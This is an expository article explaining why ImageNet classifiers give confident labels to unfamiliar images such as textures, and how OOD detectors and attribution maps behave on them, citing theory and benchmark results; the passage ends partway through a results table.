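# How ImageNet classifiers respond to textures, unseen objects and other unfamiliar images: confidence and attribution maps

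## What the classifier outputs and what an attribution map shows

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. In much of computer vision research, that list comes from ImageNet-1k, a dataset with 1,000 object classes, from dog breeds to musical instruments, and about 1.2 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. The classifier gives every picture one of its labels, even when the picture shows something outside those classes. It also returns a number that people commonly read as its confidence. Researchers have developed attribution maps (or saliency maps) so that people can check what a prediction is based on. These are heat maps that assign each pixel or region a share of responsibility for the prediction.

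Both tools are obviously useful on familiar pictures, but their value is less clear on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are images unlike the training data. An in-distribution (ID) image shows one of the listed classes and is the kind of image the classifier trained on.

### From pixels to a label

An ImageNet-1k classifier has no correct label for a close-up of woven linen that fills the frame, because its classes include velvet and wool but not linen. The image is much like the 5,640 web photographs of textures that Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, collected as the Describable Textures Dataset.

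A typical network such as ResNet-50 receives the picture as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. Layers of filters turn these into feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each place. The network then averages each feature map over its grid to produce the vector of penultimate features, 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, which records how much of each pattern the picture contains but not where. A final linear layer multiplies this vector by a separate set of weights for each class and adds a constant, producing 1,000 raw scores called logits. On the linen, features that respond to fine crossing threads would be large, and a class whose training photographs are full of such threads, perhaps "doormat", might well get the highest score.

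The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The sum runs over only the 1,000 classes, so the probabilities add up to 1 for any picture and no term stands for "none of these". The label is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

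A classifier comes closest to abstaining when its output is flat, with a probability of 0.001 for every class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that flat outputs are uncommon on OOD images, because the exponential grows so fast that a small addition to one logit shifts the probabilities a great deal. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) note in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that even leading classifiers such as EVA-02 and ConvNeXt V2 still have no built-in way to recognise inputs from outside their label list.

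A worked case makes the speed of the exponential concrete. Suppose the top logit leads each of its 999 rivals by the same margin $m$. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the top exponential gives

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + 999\,e^{-m}}$$

A logit lead of 3 gives a confidence of 0.02, and a lead of 5 gives 0.13. Increasing the lead from 7 to 10 raises the confidence from about 0.52 to about 0.96.

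The formula depends only on the lead, so adding the same constant to all 1,000 logits leaves the confidence unchanged. A picture that gives "doormat" a logit of 20 and every other class 10 gets a confidence of 0.96. So does a picture that gives "doormat" 3 and every other class −7, even though no class has much support. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. The logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, which keeps the absolute size of the logits, was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 7.11 for the house number. This is a single hand-picked pair, but the cancellation follows from the formula and holds for every softmax classifier. Large leads can also occur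 far from the training data, where a network's confidence can become arbitrarily high.

MSP can also be low for a familiar image. If the logits for two similar dog breeds tie for first place and exceed those of the other 998 classes by 10, each breed gets a probability of about 0.49, although the picture may show an ordinary dog. ImageNet-1k has many such similar classes, and *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) identified this overlap as a problem for using MSP as a sign of familiarity. In its tests on ImageNet-1k, the maximum logit separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than MSP did.

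### Two kinds of unfamiliar picture

The linen is a case of semantic shift, because the image shows none of the 1,000 classes. Another case is a photograph of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that was labelled "electric ray" in the ImageNet-1k validation set. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked it against every similar class and found none that fitted. Under covariate shift, the image does show a known class, but in an unfamiliar style, pose, setting or quality. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

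*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines the difference formally. In covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes while the labelling rule $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. In semantic shift, the test labels and training labels do not overlap. The blurry dog therefore has a correct label, while the linen has none. For this reason, most work on detection counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. A classifier should handle them, as *COOkeD* (2025) explains, and a detector should let them through. Some newer work instead treats an image as OOD whenever the classifier gets it wrong, which would put a misclassified blurry dog in the same group as the linen.

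The two shifts are easier to define separately than to tell apart in photographs. Yang and colleagues give the example of "basin", which is not an ImageNet-1k class, and "lakeside", which is. Many pictures of the two are indistinguishable. They also describe a classifier with only two classes, dog and vehicle. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is a new class under the label list but an odd-looking animal under the learned rule. Many pictures shift in both ways at once. The linen belongs to no class, and it also lacks the usual ImageNet composition of an object in front of a background. If a detector rejects it, the rejection alone does not show which difference caused it.

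A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its predictions that are correct. This definition applies as usual under covariate shift. If a classifier gives 100 blurry dogs an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 60 of them right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Under semantic shift, no prediction can be correct because none of the classes is correct. Since the softmax always gives its top class at least 0.001, every classifier is overconfident on every such image. Calling a classifier overconfident on these images is therefore informative only if we also report by how much and compare that with familiar images.

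A classifier's confidence can help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones even when the classifier is badly overconfident. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed a CIFAR-10 classifier scene photographs from another dataset. Its average confidence was 72%, although the scene categories were not among its ten labels (some scenes may well have contained a car or a ship, which are). When a random CIFAR-10 picture was compared with a random scene, the classifier was more confident about the CIFAR-10 picture 95% of the time.

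### Measuring whether confidence separates the two groups

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores an image and rejects it as unfamiliar when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score and rejects every image below some confidence. Two measures of detector performance are most common in the literature, and an invented test with 20 in-distribution photographs and 10 close-ups of cloth illustrates both.

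FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images, here 19 of the 20. A lower FPR95 is better. If that threshold is a confidence of 0.40 and 6 of the 10 cloth pictures lie above it, FPR95 is 60%.

AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random ID image as more familiar than a random OOD image, and it needs no threshold. Pairing every ID photograph with every cloth picture makes 200 pairs. If the ID photograph has the higher confidence in 170 of them, AUROC is 85%. An AUROC of 50% is chance level, and 100% is perfect separation.

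FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores differently, because FPR95 is measured at one operating point and AUROC covers all of them. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on texture photographs, replacing MSP with their logit-based score improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Papers differ in which images they treat as positive when they calculate FPR@95, and figures from the two conventions are not comparable. Rozumnyi and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, treat ID images as positive, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

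### How four common methods draw a map

An attribution method takes a classifier, an image and one class, usually the predicted one, and returns a number for each pixel or region. For the linen, these numbers would show which parts of the weave support "doormat".

The **plain gradient** map, proposed by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class's logit. Near the given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Each pixel has three colour values, so the map keeps the largest absolute derivative of the three. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network.

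Some implementations differentiate the probability instead of the logit, which matters for confident predictions. The slope of the top probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.52 and 0.04 at 0.96. Sankaran (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Saliency Maps* that a confident model's gradient can therefore be near zero even on important pixels.

**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person, so its value at any single point means little. They therefore average the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. They judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and about 50 copies worked well. They had no ground truth to test against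 and acknowledged that the scattered dots might accurately show what the network computes. They also found that display choices strongly affect how a map looks. Without a cap on the few extreme values, it can appear almost entirely black.

**Integrated Gradients.** A gradient can be zero at a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason why the output is 1. Their method starts from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image $x$:

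$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's output for the chosen class. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in $F$ along the path.

The attributions over all pixels always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Their total therefore can't be used to identify an unfamiliar image. If the linen gets 0.96 for "doormat" and the black image gets nearly 0, the attributions add up to about 0.96, as they would for a photograph of a real doormat with the same confidence. Only the distribution of the attributions over the picture could reveal a difference. Pixels that are black in the image get zero attribution under a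 black baseline, whatever their role in the classification.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. This supports the method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that proofs of this kind fix the class of attributions and the path in advance. They do not show that the map is the right explanation in any wider sense.

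**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Write $A^k$ for feature map $k$, with $Z$ grid cells. The method averages the gradient of the class logit over each map to get a weight for it, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU step):

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

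The ReLU step keeps regions that raise the class's score and drops those that lower it, which often belong to other classes. Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs because software stretches a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the older VGG networks, to the size of the picture.

In a network like ResNet-50, which averages its feature maps and then applies one linear layer, the weights $\alpha_k^c$ equal the final layer's weights for the class, up to a constant factor. Before the ReLU step, the map is therefore the logit broken down by location. This ties Grad-CAM closely to the prediction, but the map covers only one class's logit, while the confidence depends on how that logit compares with the other 999. Viewers also usually see the map rescaled to its own maximum, so the map for a weakly supported "doormat" prediction can look as bright as the map for a strongly supported one.

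### Scoring a map

If people judge an attribution map by whether it covers the object, a correct map can score badly. For example, a classifier may rely on the road to recognise a car, and a correct map would then show the road. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) therefore proposed two measures that don't rely on human judgement.

The deletion score starts from the full image and replaces pixels with a constant colour, beginning with those the map ranks as most important. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the fraction of pixels replaced. If the map ranks the pixels that matter first, the probability drops early and the area is small, so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels, most important first. A good map makes the probability rise early, so higher is better. Petsiuk and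 colleagues chose blur for insertion because pixels on a blank canvas can create false evidence. For example, the classifier may label an oval patch on plain grey as "balloon".

Both scores measure how well the map matches the classifier's behavior, not whether the label is right. A map of the linen could score very well by highlighting the threads that support the wrong label, "doormat". The scores also depend on the starting confidence. If the probability falls in a straight line to zero as pixels are removed, the deletion score is 0.48 for an image that starts at 0.96 and 0.26 for one that starts at 0.52. Lower deletion scores are better, so the second map appears better even though it is not. Comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar images therefore have to account for any difference in starting confidence.

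The evidence is mixed on whether a person looking at a map would notice that something is wrong. *GAIA* (2023), which builds an OOD detector out of attribution gradients, shows a sensible map for an ImageNet photograph and a meaningless one for a wildlife photograph whose subject is not in the label list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that in some settings the map for an OOD input looks much like the map that a model trained for such inputs would produce. Unfamiliar images like the linen therefore raise two separate questions: how confident the classifier is, and whether the map reveals a problem.

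## Theory: why an unfamiliar image can receive a confident label

The softmax can give the linen a confident label if one logit exceeds the other 999 by a large enough margin. This does not explain why a trained network would produce such a margin for a picture unlike its training data. The best-known proof that networks do this applies to inputs far outside the range of real pictures. For photographs, the explanation has to come from how the final layer uses the penultimate features, and researchers' conclusions about this partly conflict.

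### The ReLU theorem

Many image networks, including ResNet-50, use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence as close to 1 as we like.

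The proof starts from the network being piecewise linear. For a given input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its value through unchanged) or off (it outputs zero). As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network computes a single linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ has one row of weights per class. This also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling. A different pattern gives a different $V$ and $a$. Since the number of patterns is finite, the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with one linear formula.

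Multiplying an image $x$, treated as a list of pixel values, by a growing number $\alpha$ traces a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter a last one and never leave it.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $r$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_r(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_r)\cdot x + (a_k - a_r)$$

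where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Unless $(v_k - v_r)\cdot x$ happens to be exactly zero, the gap grows without bound. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ ends up ahead of every other class by any margin, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) arrives at a similar picture by studying training: fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to linear functions along every direction from the origin.

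A toy classifier with two pixels and two classes, A and B, shows the whole argument. It has two hidden units and two logits:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 - 0.2),\quad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_2 - 0.2),\quad z_A = 2h_1,\quad z_B = 2h_2$$

When the picture (0.5, 0.3) is scaled by $\alpha$, both units are off below $\alpha = 0.4$, so the logits tie at zero and the confidence is 0.5. Only the first unit is on between 0.4 and about 0.67, and both are on above that. The gap between the logits is then $2(0.5\alpha - 0.2) - 2(0.3\alpha - 0.2) = 0.4\alpha$. The confidence in A is 0.60 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.98 at 10 and 0.9997 at 20, although the ratio of the first pixel's brightness to the second's stays the same.

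The example also shows the exceptions. A picture with two equal pixels has equal logits at every scale, which is why the theorem covers "almost" any input. A ray into negative pixel values leaves both units off, so both rows of $V$ are zero, and therefore identical, and the confidence stays at 0.5.

Real pixel values have a ceiling, however. If 1 is full brightness, we can scale the picture (0.5, 0.3) only up to $\alpha = 2$, where the confidence is 0.69. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because images lie in a bounded box. The theorem also does not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar content. If we scale a photograph of a dog far enough, the confidence approaches 1, just as it does for the linen. The theorem does not cover vision transformers, because their attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities with each other and are not piecewise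 linear.

The theorem rules out some repairs. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to soften probabilities, still lets confidence approach 1, only farther from the data, and a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will not catch these inputs. Hein and colleagues also proved that the problem is specific to the architecture, since in a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, all class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. High confidence on strange inputs also occurs inside the pixel range, as with noise and fooling images, but high confidence on an ordinary close-up of cloth needs a different explanation.

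### What the final layer reads

Each class has its own weights in the final layer, and these can give the linen the same logit as a real doormat. In an invented example, three features measure crossing threads, a rectangular outline and sheen, and the weights for "doormat" are 2, 1 and 0. A photograph of a doormat with features (4, 2, 0) gets a doormat logit of 10, and so does the linen, with features (5, 0, 4). The linen's sheen distinguishes it from every doormat in the training set, but sheen has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the doormat logit.

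Sheen has zero weight for "doormat" because it helps to recognise velvet, and counting it towards both classes would cause more mistakes on familiar pictures. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the attenuation hypothesis, which is that the small weights that keep known classes apart also discard information that could reveal an unknown object. They illustrate it with one ImageNet-1k class in Hiera-H, a large transformer. They compared 40 validation photographs of the class with the photographs that the network most confidently assigned to it from NINCO, a collection of objects outside the 1,000 classes. The feature vectors of the two groups look clearly different when plotted, but the average logits were similar, at 8.96 and 8.14. A score that also compares the unweighted features with the class average separated the groups better, at 0.65 against 0.37. The example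 shows how the error arises but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because they picked the most confident unknowns for a single class.

Sometimes an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same features as a familiar one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and a detector that measured distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, because whiskers or fur were enough to rule out a truck. A network with 1,000 classes learns far more features than a network with three, but its training still does not require it to represent differences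 that separate none of its classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the resulting confident mistakes on new categories that closely resemble known ones the "familiarity trap".

### The familiarity hypothesis

Confidence still helps to spot unfamiliar images, as the CIFAR-10 results of Hendrycks and Gimpel show. To explain why, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that scores based on logits work mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, and hardly at all by detecting that something new is present. A new object usually has some of the features of a known class but fewer than a real member, so its top logit is lower.

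As part of their evidence, they trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, tested it on all ten, and counted the features that activated above a threshold of 1. Pictures of the known classes activated about 10 features, and pictures of the four new classes activated about 6.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to the background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight object classes from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that includes the outline of each object, with extra training pictures from ImageNet. They blurred only the object in each picture and recorded which features changed. Then they took 857 pictures of seven new classes and measured how far the top logit fell below its average for known objects, and how much each group of features contributed to that shortfall. In the picture with the lowest top logit, features that respond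 to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.23 points. Features that count against the class and would normally be switched off by a known object added 1.11 points, and everything else added 0.18.

Across all 857 pictures, the features that respond to an object and favour the class caused nearly all the variation in the novelty score. For the new objects with the weakest novelty signal, the contribution of these features changed sign, because they were more active than in an average picture of a known object. The hypothesis therefore accounts for confident errors as well as successful detection, since a new object that activates enough of a class's features scores as well as a member of that class, or better.

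The hypothesis also implies that a known object should seem unfamiliar when something obscures it. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but left the new ones sharp, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. They expect a new object to seem familiar when it shares the picture with a known one, because the known object activates its features and keeps the top logit high. Training on more classes should help because it produces more specific features. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, adding 80 classes to the 10 of interest raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

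Another of their predictions has held up less well. They expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average relative to the normal spread of the features. This distance uses all features, not just those with large weights for the class. With a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet-1k, the maximum logit had a much higher AUROC than the distance, at 81.8% to 63.5% on an easy set of new classes and 73.2% to 51.5% on a hard one. But in *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the two scores on 44 ImageNet models and found them about level on photographs that resemble the known classes, with an average FPR95 of 62.0% for the maximum logit and 62.5% for the distance. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 beforehand lowered the distance's average FPR95 to 52.9%. So the full feature vector contains usable signs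 of novelty, and the earlier poor results came at least partly from how the distance handled vectors of different lengths.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) concludes from the hypothesis that detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose novelty lies in features the network captures poorly.

### Do unfamiliar images have smaller features?

The familiarity hypothesis is closely related to a claim about feature norms. The norm is the length of the penultimate feature vector, which measures how strongly the features respond overall. It affects confidence because, if we ignore the constants, halving every feature halves every logit and therefore every lead. In the previous section's formula for equal rivals, reducing the lead from 10 to 5 lowers the confidence from 0.96 to 0.13. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*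 (2024) confirms that larger norms go with larger logits and higher class probabilities.

Several groups have found that unfamiliar images have smaller feature norms. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) offer a theory of why in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They construct a second, cruder classifier by replacing the weights between a hidden layer and the output with their signs, +1 or −1. Under certain conditions, the sum of the layer's feature values equals this classifier's top logit, so a small norm amounts to low confidence. The theory then relies on earlier results that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so it links the two observations but does not derive either of them. Their experiments used CIFAR-10. *DAVIS* (2026) also reports that most features have a higher mean, spread and maximum on familiar images.

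On ImageNet the pattern often reverses. Müller and Hein found that NINCO photographs tend to have larger norms than ImageNet-1k photographs, in models with and without pre-training on additional data. Noise and plain colours had small norms in most models. They attribute the contrary findings mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time. Rabinowitz and colleagues found no consistent direction, because some known classes had smaller norms than unknown objects and others had larger ones.

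This weakens the claim about norms more than it weakens the familiarity hypothesis. A class's logit depends on how much the active features overlap with that class's weights, so a photograph of an unknown object can activate many features strongly and still have a modest top logit if no single class has large weights on that combination of features.

### Drift towards a constant output

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) go further in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They argue that a network's outputs tend towards one fixed, cautious answer as inputs become less familiar. They call this answer the optimal constant solution. It is the output with the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every image. For a classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to that class's share of the training set. ImageNet-1k has roughly equal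 numbers of images in each class, so every probability is close to 0.001, which is the flat output described earlier as the nearest thing to abstaining.

They tested this on eight datasets, including two covariate shifts of ImageNet, ImageNet-R (artistic renderings of known classes) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The better this model separated the two, the closer the classifier's average output was to the constant. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers and for several training losses.

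Their explanation is that the signal inside the network shrinks when an image is unfamiliar. In a trained network, the weights of each layer respond mainly to a few directions, and familiar images produce features along those directions. Unfamiliar images produce features that lie partly outside them, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, leaving the constants that every layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage under rotation and added noise in networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. They also set the signal to zero near the end of the network and found that the constants alone produced almost exactly the optimal constant solution.

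This result is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two concern different inputs. The theorem applies to an input whose pixel values grow without limit, and whose features eventually grow too. Kang and colleagues restrict their theoretical analysis to inputs of bounded size and examine what happens when the input's direction changes. A single ReLU network without added constants can double its output whenever the input doubles and still respond weakly to an input of normal size that does not align with the directions it has learned.

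It is less clear how widely the drift occurs. Kang and colleagues studied only covariate shift, so a correct label existed for every test image. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (pictures with small changes designed to mislead the classifier), and say they can't yet specify when the drift will occur. They also measured an average over a whole dataset, which can move towards the constant even if a minority of images keep a confidence near 1. In Müller and Hein's measurements, noise and plain colours had small norms, which is consistent with a shrinking signal, but sharp photographs of new objects often had large ones.

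This drift toward a constant output does not make an ordinary classifier safe, because the output is still a distribution over known labels. Kang and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, which was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never did.

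The table applies the three accounts to specific pictures. The entries are inferences from the mechanisms, not measurements.

| Picture | ReLU theorem | Class-related features | Drift towards a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photograph scaled far beyond the pixel range | High confidence | High, as all features grow | Outside its scope |
| Linen with threads like a doormat's | No prediction | High | Low, if the drift extends to semantic shift |
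| New species that resembles a listed one | No prediction | High | Little change, as the shift is small |
| Known object, heavily blurred | No prediction | Low | Low |
| Plain grey picture | No prediction | Low | Low |

The accounts lead to different predictions for the linen image, which is very unlike the training photographs overall but activates the features of one class. Li and colleagues tested a similar case, the "Striped" category of the Describable Textures Dataset. The uncertainty of ImageNet-1k classifiers on these images was indistinguishable from their uncertainty on familiar images, and every confidence-based detector they tried performed at about chance level. For stripes, at least, class-related features seem to affect confidence more than the overall difference from the training photographs does.

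### Uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity of the input

Li and colleagues use such results to argue that the whole approach is misconceived. A classifier's probabilities express uncertainty about which of the known labels is right. Detecting an unfamiliar image requires the probability that the image comes from a different source altogether. We can write the difference as a product:

$$P(c \mid x) = P(c \mid x,\ \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

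The left side is the probability that the image shows class $c$ when "none of these" is also a possible answer. The softmax estimates only the first factor on the right, and training on only known classes provides no examples for learning the second. For the linen, the second factor is 0 even if the first is 0.96. For a photograph of a monitor on a desk, both ImageNet-1k classes, the second factor is 1, although the first may be split evenly between the two labels.

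Li and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in their experiments. Uncertainty was much higher for ImageNet-1k photographs that show objects from several classes than for other familiar photographs. When they compared only these photographs with the unfamiliar images in Yang and colleagues' ImageNet-OOD dataset, AUROC was only around 60%. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on unfamiliar images. Detectors based on logits or probabilities had an average FPR95 above 60%, so they accepted most unfamiliar images as familiar.

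They argue that using the features directly doesn't remove the difficulty. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet-1k from the harder test sets. A real detector does worse because it has no information about which features to use. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made textures harder to detect.

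They also reject two popular remedies. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, which would vanish with unlimited training data, but unfamiliar images would still exist. An extra "none of these" class works only when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar images the network later receives. Li and colleagues added such a class to a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network handled bottles and cans well but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two known classes.

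Confidence does not measure familiarity, but it can still rank images by familiarity if the two tend to vary together. The familiarity hypothesis and the drift towards a constant both give reasons to expect this, because an image with fewer class-related features usually gets smaller logit leads and therefore lower confidence. How closely the two vary together can only be determined empirically.

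Li and colleagues call part of the error irreducible based on an oracle, a linear classifier that uses one network's penultimate features. A nonlinear detector, or one that uses earlier layers, could in principle find differences that the oracle misses. Different training also changes the features, and Li and colleagues agree that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, though they say the gain is slow. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pre-trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

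Müller and Hein's results can support either side. Rescaling the feature vectors required no unfamiliar images and reduced the average FPR95 by almost 10 percentage points, so at least that much of the error was avoidable. But the improved detector still accepted as familiar about half of the unfamiliar photographs that resemble known classes. FPR95 ranged from 28.7% for a large EVA-02 network to above 70% for some small networks.

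Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces the failure on one benchmark to a class that was labelled unfamiliar in the test set even though the model had trained on it. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this finding as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, who used clean benchmarks.

The reply is strongest for large collections of images, where a tendency is enough to sort most familiar pictures from most unfamiliar ones. For a single picture, Li and colleagues' argument is stronger. If the linen and a real doormat both get a confidence of 0.96, we can't use that number to tell them apart, however well confidence separates the two groups on average.

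## Experiments with constructed images: noise, mixed textures and generated scenes

Researchers who construct their own test images can control what goes into them, so it is easier to tell which property of an image produced the label than it was with the linen close-up. Because few of these images resemble anything a user would submit, they are better evidence of which errors a classifier can make than of how often it makes them.

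### Fooling images

A fooling image is a picture that people can't recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) made such images for *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* by running an evolutionary search against AlexNet, an early ImageNet-1k network. Their program stored one picture for each class. In every generation it copied some of the stored pictures, changed the copies at random and ran them through the network. A copy replaced the stored picture for a class if the network gave it higher confidence for that class.

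When each pixel varied independently, the images looked like television static. Their median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. When a small network instead computed each pixel's colour from its position, the images had regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, and median confidence reached about 88% after 5,000 generations. Once we know the label, we can recognise a fragment of the class in many of these patterns, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since a fragment can activate the features of a class without the rest of the object.

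Fooling images prove that unrecognisable pictures with confident labels exist for many classes, but they don't show how often an ordinary picture has the same effect. The search that produces them tests each change on the classifier and keeps only those that raise its confidence. If one random change in 10,000 raises the confidence slightly, the search keeps that change and discards the rest. It can therefore reach a confidence of 0.99 even if almost every picture it tried scored close to zero.

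### Noise, stripes and plain colours

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduces 17 "unit tests", named after the checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. Each contains 400 simple images that were not optimised against any classifier. Some tests use raw or blurred noise, and one uses ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. Others use images in a single colour (black, white, grey or random) or stripes in random colours. A detector fails a test if its FPR95, the share of the images that it accepts as familiar, exceeds 10%.

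The table gives the FPR95 for three classifiers and three detection scores, with "none" for 0% and "all" for 100%. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The cosine score compares the direction of the penultimate feature vector with that of each class's average feature vector, regardless of length. In the binary noise images, each colour value of each pixel is either 0 or full brightness, with equal probability.

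| Classifier | Score | Black | White | Random colour | Binary noise | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | MSP | none | none | none | none | 0.2% |
| | Mahalanobis | none | none | none | none | none |
| | Cosine | none | none | none | none | none |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k only | MSP | none | none | none | none | 60.5% |
| | Mahalanobis | all | all | all | all | 87.5% |
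| | Cosine | none | none | none | none | 27.5% |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | MSP | none | none | none | none | 13.5% |
| | Mahalanobis | all | all | 2.8% | 42.5% | none |
| | Cosine | none | none | none | none | none |

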